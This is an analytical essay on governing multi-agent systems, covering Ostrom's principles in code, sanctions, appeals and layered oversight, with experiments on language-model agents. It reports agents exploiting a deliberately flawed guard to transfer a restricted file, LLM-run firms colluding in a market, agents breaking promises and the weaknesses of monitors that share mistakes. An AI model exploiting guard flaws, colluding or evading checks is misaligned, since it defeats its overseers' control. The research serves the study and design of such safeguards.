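The code also narrows Principle 4. Ostrom allowed monitors who use the resource themselves or who answer to its users, and the code takes only the first option. It requires the monitor to be a member and lets the head appoint it, but gives the other members no way to hold it to account. This satisfies the wording of the principle, but in a fishing village a monitor who is also a user has to face the other users every day, which is itself a form of accountability.

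The logic gives the head duties, such as declaring the true result of a vote. However, the rules attach no penalty to breaking these duties and treat only taking too much as an offence.

### The simulation

Pitt and colleagues then tested the principles by simulation. They rewrote the logic by hand as functions in the programming language C++, which they list as a limitation, since a translated rule may differ from the original. *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, a later account for general readers by Pitt and Diaconescu, instead describes the logic as running directly, as a program in the language Prolog.

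Each simulated institution starts with 100 members, 20 outsiders and a pool that holds at most 10,000 units. Under the queue method, each member demands an average of 50 units in nine rounds out of ten, so total demand is about 4,500 units a round. The pool refills every round, but the refill rate changes every 50 rounds. When the rate is low, the pool gains at most 3,500 units a round, and the members have to hold back to avoid emptying it. An institution fails if its pool runs out or it has no members left.

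Half the outsiders steal from the pool in every experiment. In some experiments, half the members also cheat, taking up to 20% more than their allocation. In some experiments, 5% of members take the wrong amount by mistake. Each check on a member uses 50 units from the pool, so checking a tenth of the 100 members uses 500 units a round.

Pitt and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and added the principles in order. The last column shows the total that agents took from the pool over an institution's life. The theoretical maximum is about 2,002 thousand units.

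| Members | Principles in force | Result | Units taken (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1 | All fail at around round 140 | 597 |
| All honest | 1 and 2 | A fifth last more than twice as long | 780 |
| All honest | 1 to 3 | All last the full run | 1,993 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | 1 to 3 | Four-fifths fail before round 140, the rest soon after round 300 | 765 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | 1 to 4 | Few run out of resources, but well over 50 members are gone | 1,000 |
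| Half cheat, some make mistakes | 1 to 5 | None run out of resources | 1,537 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | 1 to 6 | Very few run out; more members stay | 1,581 |

In the fifth row, Principle 4 applies alone, with no limits on the sanction, and the gatekeeper expels a member for the first reported offence. Only 50 members were inclined to cheat, so an institution that loses well over 50 has also expelled honest members for mistakes. Gentler sanctions kept many of those honest members in.

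The third row is stronger evidence for frequent decisions than for letting members vote. When members vote, they do so every round, so they can switch to rationing as soon as the pool starts to shrink. When they don't vote, an outside party chooses the allocation method by the same process, but only once every 50 rounds. An outside party that chose every round might have done just as well.

### Are the principles necessary and sufficient?

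Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are "necessary and sufficient conditions" for electronic institutions that last and manage their resources sustainably. That would mean that no institution could last without the principles and that every institution that had them would last.

Taken literally, the results contradict both halves of the claim. Institutions with honest members lasted the full run with only three principles. Pitt and colleagues allow for this, saying the other three become necessary once members misbehave. But even with cheating members, no institution ran out of resources under five principles, so the sixth was not necessary for survival. When they added the sixth, an appeals procedure, a few institutions failed. The procedure sometimes excused deliberate cheats, which affected whether they reformed. Appeals did help keep members in the institution, which is a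 good reason to have them apart from survival.

The experiments also did not test most of the principles for necessity. That would require starting with all six and removing them one at a time. Pitt and colleagues only added the principles in order, so they never tried, for example, graduated sanctions and appeals in an institution whose members had no vote. They did not test Principles 7 and 8 at all.

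The same principle can also save one institution and ruin another, depending on their members. When all the members were honest, checking 10% of them every round used up so much of the pool that all 100 institutions failed before round 150. Very few failed when they checked 1%. When half the members cheated and none made mistakes, checking more members worked better. Only 30% of the institutions that checked 10% of members failed. Of those that checked 1%, about 95% failed before round 175, and the rest failed by round 410. Pitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers must fit the principles to the population, and that an institution would need some way to learn what its members are like.

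In this model, the principles can still protect an institution against particular problems, such as theft by outsiders or mistakes by members, provided they don't do more harm than the problem itself.

Even that depends on a narrow idea of misbehaviour. In the simulation, a cheating member takes a little too much but never bribes the monitor or plans with other cheats to win a vote. Pitt and Diaconescu write that people break rules by accident, by necessity or out of malice. The simulation has versions of accident and malice, but no agent takes extra because it would otherwise fail at something important. Its appeals are therefore easier to decide than those in a human court, because they only require separating mistakes from greed.

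Pitt and Diaconescu also point out that rules chosen by the software agents they affect may not be fair, because the agents have no understanding of fairness. Pitt, Busquets and MacBeth responded by coding a second theory, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account of distributive justice. Rescher listed seven grounds on which people claim a share, including need, effort and equality, and argued that none is adequate on its own. The software ranks the agents on each relevant ground and combines the rankings through a points-based vote, and the agents decide how much weight each ground should have. Allocations could be very unequal in a single round but were very fair over many rounds, and fairer than those from rationing, queuing or random assignment. Coding another theory can therefore restore something that was lost when an earlier one was coded, but only after a researcher has noticed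 that it is missing.

The simulation's assumptions about officials matter most for checks and balances. Pitt and colleagues assume that the monitor is completely reliable, and they state that the only forbidden actions agents can perform in the simulation are physical ones, such as taking too much. In the logic, a gatekeeper can have the power to expel anyone but permission to expel only persistent offenders, so it could abuse its power. The simulation makes this abuse impossible by letting only members break rules, so it cannot show how an institution would cope with a dishonest monitor.

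### Rules that nobody can break

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced this field to the distinction between regimentation, as in Eigg's fuses, and regulation, which lets agents break a norm and responds when they do. Regimentation removes the need to pay for monitoring or decide on a sanction. It also suits cases where an action would do irreversible harm, since a penalty afterwards is of little use.

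Code enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones. Suppose the village limits each house to 2 kW in the evening, and one January night a resident's boiler breaks down. She needs an electric heater that would take her over the limit. If the limit is a norm, she can turn the heater on and ask the reviewer the next day to waive the penalty. If the meter enforces the limit, she has no heating, and the reviewer has no case to consider because she never broke the rule.

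Violations can also be evidence that a rule is bad. If 30 of the 96 households exceed the limit on the same night, the residents will suspect that the limit is too low. If the meters enforce the limit, all 96 households comply, and the records look much the same whether or not the limit is too low.

A designer can recover some of this. The meter could log each time it withholds power, and residents could apply for an exception or press an override button that alerts the reviewer. But somebody has to think of these additions, and they bring back some of the work that regimentation was meant to save. If nobody ever questions the overrides, residents can exceed the limit whenever they like.

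### Written rules and guards

With agents built on language models, a designer can state a rule in English instead of logic. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares such written rules with guards, which are programs that check each proposed action and block forbidden ones. The August 2026 preprint is the first from a research programme called POLIS and covers 5,280 episodes in five studies.

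In the main study, a planning agent works for an organisation, Alpha, and holds a restricted file. It can give the job to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only with approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised procedure to remove sensitive content. Using the outside specialist earns 10 points. Using the internal one earns 10, 8, 5 or 2, and the lower values make it less attractive to obey the rule by staying inside Alpha. Asking for approval opens an authorised outside route worth 9 points.

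Abdullah X ran four language models through 96 scenarios under each of six conditions, for 384 episodes per condition. An episode counts as a violation only if a forbidden transfer takes place.

| Condition | Violations | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
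| Guard that trusts an alterable record | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that trusts the original permission | 0 | 367 |

The two zeros had different causes. Under the detailed written rule, no agent attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the guard that relied on the original permission, agents attempted one in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then finished the task within the rules. It could because a blocked agent keeps control and can try something else, including asking for approval. This guard regiments the transfer but leaves a lawful way to get an exception, which the resident with the broken boiler didn't have.

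The detailed rule is one of Madison's parchment barriers, and it held in this study, but there are reasons not to rely on it. In a separate study that described the same tasks in different words, agents under the detailed rule committed violations in 1.7% of episodes, compared with none under the better guard. Agents given the file's original permission as well as a detailed rule committed seven violations, although the addition might have been expected to help. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of forbidden transfers of nearly 1%.

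The weaker guard could stop a transfer, but the record it consulted could be wrong. All 22 of its failures came from scenarios that Abdullah X had built to expose this flaw. DeepSeek V3.2 caused 18 of them and Mistral Small 4 caused the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini caused none. The flaw was deliberate, but nobody had told the models to look for one, and the experiment showed that some would exploit it anyway.

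The detailed rule gave agents more information about what the restriction covered than the weaker guard's instructions did, so the two conditions differed in information as well as enforcement. The difference between 0 and 22 violations therefore doesn't show that written rules work better than guards. The comparison between the two guards is more useful. In the 96 episodes built around the flaw, the weaker guard let 22 violations through and the better one let none through.

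Abdullah X acknowledges the study's limits. The workflows are scripted, with a short list of possible actions and at most six moves. Only the planning agent makes decisions, because an episode ends as soon as that agent hands the task to a capable specialist. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups of agents that negotiate or conspire. Most of the models are small, and a stronger model might follow a written rule more faithfully or find flaws in a guard more easily. POLIS is also a new research group, so others need to replicate its results.

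### When only the wording changes

Agents can get information from a norm as well as being restricted by it, and another of the POLIS studies isolates the effect of that information. Four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the software caps every request at 30. The agents can see the cap in only one of two versions. Among agents that needed less than 30 and pursued their own payoff, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 when the cap was visible. When the agents' goal was to maximise the total benefit, such requests rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. Some agents had begun to treat the limit as a target, somewhat as parents treated the nursery's fine for lateness as a price. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced these requests to zero.

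These effects are small. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, found a much larger one with a harsher rule. The paper proposes testing the rules of a multi-agent system by changing one at a time while keeping the agents and their task the same. In its example game, three agents hold 12 units between them and choose how much to contribute to a shared target. If they miss the target, a rule determines who is eliminated: the poorest agent, the richest, one chosen at random, one chosen by vote, or no one until the last round, when all are eliminated.

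Chen ran 33,924 games with seven language models, in 228 combinations of starting wealth and target. Changing only the rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost only 9% of agents that way, but it was the most dangerous rule for four of the other models. Pitt and colleagues similarly found that the right amount of monitoring depended on who the members were. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 combinations.

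Chen then changed the rule's wording without changing the payoffs. In a one-round game with GPT-5.1, the rule either named the agent that would bear the loss or kept that agent anonymous. The group eliminated the targeted agent in 22% of games when it was anonymous and in 81% when it was named. Anonymity offered less protection over several rounds, because the agents worked out the hidden rule by observing which agents were eliminated.

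Chen chose GPT-5.1 for this test because it was the model most prone to exploiting others, so the effect may well be smaller in other models. The game is also much simpler than a working system. Still, a programmer who saw only the payoffs would have thought the two versions of the rule were identical. None of the five rules lets an agent contest its elimination, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the targeted agents an appeal would have saved.

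## Sanctions with and without appeal

Appeals are most valuable where accusations are often wrong and sanctions are heavy. The public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation, lets researchers quantify both.

### The public goods game

Each of $n$ members holds one unit and either contributes it to a common fund or keeps it. The fund multiplies the contributions by $m$, where $1 < m < n$, and pays every member an equal share, including those who kept their unit. Contributing a unit returns only $m/n$ of it to the contributor, so a member gains $1 - m/n$ by keeping it.

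Suppose five households in the village can each pay £1 a week to maintain a shared battery, and every £1 spent saves the five £2 in total, or 40p each. A household gets back only 40p of its own £1, so it gains 60p by not paying. But if all five pay, each spends £1 and saves £2, so each is £1 better off than if nobody had paid.

Now add a program that fines households for not paying. It catches a household that withheld its £1 with probability $q$, the detection rate, and wrongly accuses a household that paid with probability $f$, the false-accusation rate. If the fine is $s$, a household that withholds expects to lose $qs$ and a household that pays expects to lose $fs$. Paying is therefore the better choice only if

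$$(q - f)\,s > 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

If the program accuses innocent and guilty households equally often, no fine is large enough, because paying doesn't make a fine any less likely.

If $q = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, the fine has to exceed 0.6/0.4, or £1.50. At that level, a household that always pays loses about 60p a week to mistaken fines, out of the £1 it gains from full cooperation. Now suppose appeals overturn three quarters of the false accusations but none of the correct ones. The false-accusation rate falls to 0.1, the fine need only exceed 0.6/0.7, or about 86p, and the honest household's average loss falls to about 9p.

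These figures depend on how well the appeals separate the innocent from the guilty:

| What appeals overturn | $q$ | $f$ | Fine must exceed | Honest household's weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no appeals) | 0.8 | 0.4 | £1.50 | 60p |
| Three quarters of false accusations | 0.8 | 0.1 | 86p | 9p |
| Three quarters of false accusations, a quarter of correct ones | 0.6 | 0.1 | £1.20 | 12p |
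| Three quarters of all accusations | 0.2 | 0.1 | £6.00 | 60p |

At the smallest fine that works, the honest household's loss is $\frac{f}{q-f}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)$, which depends on the accuser only through the ratio of $q$ to $f$. An appeals procedure that overturns three quarters of all fines, deserved or not, does not change that ratio. The village has to quadruple the fine, so honest households are no better off than without appeals. This is a practical worry because the appeals that Pitt and colleagues simulated sometimes excused deliberate cheats.

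The lower fine also works only as long as innocent households use the appeal. If they stop, $f$ goes back to 0.4, and an 86p fine makes withholding only 34p less attractive, which is less than the 60p gain. An appeal against an 86p fine saves an innocent household 64p on average, so a filing fee above 64p would stop them from appealing.

The model assumes that households care only about their own money and know both error rates. It also assumes that fining costs nothing and that one household's actions don't affect whether the program accuses another. In the model, appeals are free and immediate, and a household that wins gets everything back. Experiments with people show how some of these assumptions fail.

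### How people punish one another

Economists usually let the players punish each other. In the standard version, four people each receive 20 tokens, and every token a player contributes pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The players then see what the others contributed and can pay one token to take three from another player. A purely selfish player would never do this in the last round, since it costs money and earns nothing.

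In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) ran this game with 240 students and changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Punishers therefore could not benefit if the people they punished later contributed more, but most students punished someone anyway, usually a player who had contributed little. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) draws on this experiment and the later one by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, and puts the average final-round contribution at 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

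Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter got much less encouraging results when they ran the game for ten rounds in fixed groups, with 1,120 participants in 16 cities (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Punishment of contributors was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weaker, although a comparison of 16 samples made up mostly of students can't establish which caused the other. In terms of the battery example, $f$ was close enough to $q$ in some cities to remove most of the benefit of punishing.

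One likely motive is revenge by people who were punished for contributing little. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, tested revenge directly by adding a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish back. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups without punishment.

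Retaliation meets most of the conditions for a check. The punished player has the means to penalise the punisher, knows what happened and has a strong motive to act. But players can retaliate against a fair punishment as easily as an unfair one, so retaliation has much the same effect as the indiscriminate appeals in the last row of the table. An appeal is better because someone else decides whether the player deserved the punishment.

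Even accurate appeals can't repair every sanction. The nursery example that Bellman and colleagues used as a warning comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks of counting late parents, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four made no change. Lateness in the six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

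In the battery model, a fine that is too small does nothing, but it can't make matters worse. The Haifa fine did make matters worse, apparently because parents treated it as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse than a small charge would happen to them. An appeals panel would have upheld nearly every fine, because the parents really were late.

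### How language-model agents punish one another

Teo repeated the punishment game with agents built on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available language models. The option to punish did not increase cooperation at any size. Final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. Three of the middle-sized models tended to punish the agents that contributed most, while the largest tended to punish those that contributed least.

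The agents showed almost no sign of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was always close to zero. If this result held more widely, designers could worry less about the breakdown that Nikiforakis found. But the study is a working draft by one researcher on one family of fairly small, older models. Its software also recorded any answer it couldn't parse as no punishment.

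Agents can also choose whether to live under sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people repeatedly chose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. Most people started in the group without sanctions, but by the end 92.9% were in the group with them. In the 2025 version, seven copies of a language model chose between the same two options in each of 15 rounds. The software reshuffled the agents' names every round, which made it hard for them to retaliate for what another agent had done in earlier rounds.

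Agents built on Llama 3.3 70B chose the sanctioning group 99.6% of the time and contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, slightly more than the 18.3 contributed by people. Agents built on o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, chose it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. They often explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. The cooperative groups hardly ever punished, so sanctions may not have been what held them together. People in the 2006 experiment handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, compared with 0.00 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Llama. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games in early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, so the differences between the models matter less now than the finding that agents can join a sanctioning institution without using its sanctions.

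In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the power to punish. Groups of five played with 20 tokens each and $m = 1.6$. A manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, with each token spent removing three from the punished agent. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6, which the manager can cancel by spending five, so the budget covers at most two complete free riders per round.

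Agents built on Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager or communication, and in 100% with both. Messages accounted for part of this change, since communication alone could raise the figure to 95%. Qwen Plus rose from 0% to between 56% and 76% but kept breaking promises about how much it would contribute. Most of the models broke such promises more often when punishment became anonymous, and GPT-4o's rate went from 0% to 2.4%. The agents could vote in some versions of the game, but no rule let a worker contest a particular punishment.

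In all three experiments, punishers see exactly what everyone contributed. They may be spiteful or careless, but they can't be mistaken about the facts. The experiments therefore leave out the kind of error that appeals are best at correcting.

### A market with automatic fines

A punisher can be mistaken when it has to infer an offence from indirect evidence, as competition authorities do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic sanctions in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make two products. They could not talk to each other, but they could still collude by each leaving one product to the other, which raises the price of both products.

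In the sanctioned version of the market, a detector compares the firms' output with fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change their output at the same moment, output that stays suspiciously similar, products that one firm dominates and firms that concentrate on one product. A second program then moves the firm through a ladder of penalties:

- a public warning, which costs nothing;
- a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200;
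- suspension from the market, for example for five rounds.

A firm earns a credit after two rounds of good behaviour and can use it to reduce its fine by one level. A public file lists every status a firm can have and every permitted change of status, and the software can make only those changes.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this version with an unregulated market and with one in which the firms' instructions merely prohibited collusion. They ran each version 90 times, using six combinations of models, and graded the outcomes from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

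| Version | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Automatic sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the average grade in all six combinations. The written prohibition did far worse here than the detailed rule that Abdullah X tested, perhaps because colluding was more profitable and the offence was harder to define. The prohibition also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, and profit was the reason to collude.

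Some of the improvement may not have come from the fines. Sanctioned firms also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify across products. None of the three versions gave firms the notices without the fines, so the effect of the advice alone is unclear. The grades also use the same measures of concentration and specialisation as the detector, so a firm that learned to stay under the thresholds would earn a better grade even if customers gained little.

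Omitting false accusations is a bigger gap. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the size of sanctions using the condition $pS \ge \Delta\pi$, where $p$ is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, $S$ is the expected loss from the sanction and $\Delta\pi$ is the profit from colluding. This is the battery condition with the false accusation rate, $f$, set to zero. In the battery example, a 75p fine would meet this condition, since 0.8 × 75p is 60p. But if the program also accuses 40% of the households that pay, the fine reduces the gain from withholding by only 30p, and withholding is still profitable.

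The detector's thresholds are set to miss some collusion rather than penalise fair competition, but the study gives no measured rate of false accusations. An innocent firm could trigger the detector in several ways. In the sample instructions, one product costs the firm $40 a unit and the other $50, so the firm has a good reason to make more of the cheaper one. A firm's record also depends on its rival. If the rival stops making a product, the remaining firm has the whole market for it, however fairly it behaves. The rules withhold relief while a market remains too concentrated.

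Over the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It refused 244 requests to suspend a firm because the evidence had not lasted long enough, and suspended firms only 12 times, so the system does limit its harshest penalty. Penalties also expire, and credits reduce fines. But a firm earns relief by changing its behaviour, and an innocent firm has nothing to change and no way to argue that the detector was wrong.

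Adding an appeal process would not be difficult. The public file could include a "contested" status that pauses a fine while an independent reviewer examines it, and the system already keeps a permanent record of the evidence behind each penalty. It would be harder to find a reviewer that can tell competition from collusion better than the detector can.

Another response is to make accusations unnecessary. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 trading agents that could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. They compared eight arrangements, including costly sanctions, a complaints procedure and a version of the Cournot system. Mediation was the most resilient. It lets two agents hand a trade to a neutral program that either delivers both sides or cancels it. This is close to regimentation,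 and it leaves little to punish or appeal. But mediation suits exchanges that a program can carry out itself, and the battery households have none. Ng and Shen tested each mechanism separately, so their results don't show whether sanctions work better alongside a complaints procedure.

### When the accused does not object

An appeals process can correct a mistaken sanction only if someone files an appeal, and language-model agents may be poor at defending themselves. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It (2026)* describes a test in which an agent does a job correctly and is then falsely told that its work caused a fault. The evidence that would clear the agent is in a remote system it can't reach. The agent should leave its work alone and ask for that evidence. According to the paper's subtitle, agents instead "damage correct work when falsely accused".

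An agent like that would probably pay a mistaken fine and start correcting behaviour that was never wrong. In the village, this would bring back the 40% false-accusation rate while the fine stayed at 86p, so honest households would lose money and withholding would be profitable again. A designer could avoid relying on the accused to appeal by automatically sending every fine, or a random sample of them, to a reviewer. That takes more work, since the reviewer must also examine fines nobody would have disputed.

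### Computational justice

Jeremy Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Régis Riveret have argued for a broader approach they call computational justice. They translate five kinds of justice, including fair distribution, into logic and then into programs, as Pitt had done with Ostrom's principles. For sanctions, it adds requirements of proportion, fair procedure and redress, which the battery model lacks.

Proportionality limits how severe a punishment can be, even when a heavier one would deter more people. Suppose the village's program detects only 10% of the households that withhold and accuses 5% of those that pay. The model's fine for withholding £1 is then just over £12. An honest household still loses an average of 60p a week, but as an occasional £12 bill that a poor household may be unable to pay. Someone who sees punishment purely as deterrence can accept this, but not someone who thinks a punishment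 should fit the offence, a view closer to Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions.

Proportion also depends on whether a member broke a rule by accident, by necessity or out of malice. *Deliberative Curation (2026)*, a proposed set of rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, applies part of this distinction. Malfunctioning agents go into quarantine, which limits their influence but doesn't count towards heavier penalties, and they can return once repaired. Dishonest agents face sanctions that can end in permanent restriction. The system can reclassify a case if a punished agent turns out to have only malfunctioned. The claim that this keeps wrongful sanctions rare rests on an informal argument, not a measured error rate.

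Two basic principles of fair procedure come from Roman law: the other side must be heard, and nobody may judge their own case. In the simulated institutions of 2012, the head who hears appeals also appoints the monitor, and so has some interest in upholding the monitor's reports. A separate reviewer would not have that interest, but might well make the same mistakes as the accuser if both were built on the same language model.

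The legal scholar Lawrence Solum, whose work Pitt and colleagues draw on, separates an easy problem of procedure from a hard one. The easy problem is how to reach accurate decisions at an acceptable cost. The hard problem is why anyone should obey a decision they believe is mistaken, and part of Solum's answer is that they had an adequate chance to participate. The hard problem also applies to software agents. A program doesn't need to feel that it had a fair hearing, but the household behind it can leave the scheme if it thinks the fines are arbitrary. A hearing can also improve accuracy, because the household may know something the meter doesn't record, for example that its payment failed because of a fault at the bank.

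Redress means repairing the harm from a wrong decision. Pitt and colleagues suggest two standards from contract law as models. One puts the victim in the position they would have reached if the other party had kept the contract, and the other puts them where they would be if they had never signed it. The difference matters for suspensions. Suppose the village excludes an accused household from the battery scheme for the week that its appeal takes. A household that wins has still missed £1 of benefit, which is more than the 86p fine. It needs that £1 as well as readmission to be no worse off than if the program had made no mistake.

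Redress is harder when agents act quickly and arbitration is slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)*, a framework for agents that deal with one another across organisations, recommends that contracts name an arbitrator, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel valuable commitments. It acknowledges that people can only undo such agreements "at human speed". By the time an arbitrator cancels one sale, an agent may have resold the goods several times. Holding large payments briefly before they become final would help, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that makes the agents useful.

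### When the score belongs to a person

Sanctions aimed at software often end up penalizing people. Under *AgentCity (2026)*, a proposed system for governing economies of agents, human owners can lose a deposit or some of their reputation if their agent misbehaves. This gives owners a good reason to supervise their agents, but it also means they can lose money when an agent is falsely accused.

Other systems score people directly. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) traces the idea to a 2013 proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who thought feedback from data could regulate society better than inspections and fixed rules. He pointed to taxi apps, where passengers rate their drivers and "drivers who provide poor service are eliminated". The main elements of his proposal were a clear goal, live measurements of whether the system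 is reaching it, and rules that change in response, none of which gives a driver a way to dispute a rating.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe similar scoring on eBay and in health insurance, and constant monitoring of staff in Amazon's warehouses. They also discuss China's social credit system, in which people and organisations can be blacklisted for "trust-breaking acts" such as tax evasion. They may then lose access to government programmes, high-speed trains and hotels. One wrong entry can therefore affect several parts of a person's life, and the person may have to correct it in each.

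Even a small error rate matters when a system scores many people. If an app has 10,000 drivers, 200 of them dangerous, and it removes 80% of the dangerous drivers and 2% of the others, it removes 160 dangerous drivers and 196 safe ones. More than half of those who lose their work have done nothing wrong. A safe driver who gets the job back after two months may already have fallen behind on the rent or sold the car, and compensation for lost fares won't undo that.

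The feedback O'Reilly relied on would not reveal the mistake. Average ratings would probably rise after the removals, because most of the dangerous drivers would be gone. The 196 safe drivers would carry no more passengers, so they would get no new ratings to show that removing them was a mistake. Unless the company reinstates some drivers at random and watches how they do, it will learn about these 196 mainly from their appeals.

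## When one agent oversees another

The reviewer who hears a driver's appeal can also be careless or corrupt. The company could appoint somebody to check the reviewer's rulings, but that person might need checking too, and so on without end. In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced this regress to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because nobody could trust the guards. Plato had been more hopeful, and a speaker in his *Republic* finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

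### How human institutions end the regress

Hurwicz distinguished the game a set of rules describes from the game people actually play. The rules allow only legal moves, but players can also cheat, so somebody has to make cheating less attractive than obeying. Whoever does that job can cheat as well. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors.

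That chain ended when officials further up ran a sting operation that led to arrests. Hurwicz thought they probably acted out of self-interest, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. The last overseer in a chain therefore does not need to be unusually honest, as long as he gains from exposing the others.

Hurwicz described several other solutions. A device can enforce a rule without a guard, as when spikes in a car park slash the tyres of drivers who use an unauthorised exit. The fuses on Eigg work the same way, though less harshly. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discourage it in others. Voters can also remove an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates, and they have a reason to, because they suffer when enforcement is bad.

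Overseers can also form a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3 as well as the treasure. Hurwicz claimed that this works only if watching makes the guards truthful. Otherwise, the three could agree to split the treasure and hide the theft well by vouching for one another.

Many institutions also limit how long an overseer may serve. An overseer can still take bribes, but only until the term ends, when a successor who wasn't involved can examine the records. As with the village's evaluator, the party under review shouldn't decide whether the overseer's term is renewed.

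Fixed terms and circles both assume that one overseer differs from the next, which may be false for software. If the village replaces its reviewer every year with a new copy of the same model, the new copy will probably make much the same rulings. Three copies in a circle will tend to accept the same false explanation. The households can still act as Hurwicz's voters, but only if they find out that something has gone wrong.

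### What shared mistakes do to a group of checkers

Suppose three programs examine every cut-off that the village's operator proposes, and any one of them can stop it. Each misses a wrongful cut-off with probability $p = 0.1$. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it with probability $p^3 = 0.001$.

Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each program's misses comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a faulty meter that sends them the same false reading. This common cause makes them all fail with probability $\beta p$. Each program also misses for reasons of its own, with probability $(1-\beta)p$. With $n$ programs, the probability that all of them miss the wrongful cut-off is about

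$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n$$

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. With three programs and $\beta = 0.3$, the first term is 0.03 and the second is about 0.0003. The village would therefore carry out about 3% of wrongful cut-offs instead of 0.1%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | 1 checker | 2 checkers | 3 checkers | 10 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
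| 0.1 | 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 3.49% | 3.03% | 3.00% |

The first term doesn't depend on $n$, so extra checkers can't reduce it. If $\beta$ is 0.3, adding seven more programs to the first three prevents hardly any of the remaining mistakes. Keeping three programs and reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 prevents about two thirds of the remaining mistakes.

Extra checkers also stop more justified cut-offs. If each program wrongly stops 5% of them and these mistakes are unrelated, three programs together stop about 14%. Designers often avoid this by having a panel decide by majority vote, but most of the panel can still make the same mistake.

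The model is rough because it assumes that a cause affects either all the programs or only one. In practice, two of the three might share a weakness that the third doesn't have.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

It is hard to guess $\beta$ for a group of language models because developers rarely publish all their training data, so researchers have compared the models' mistakes instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions).

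For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

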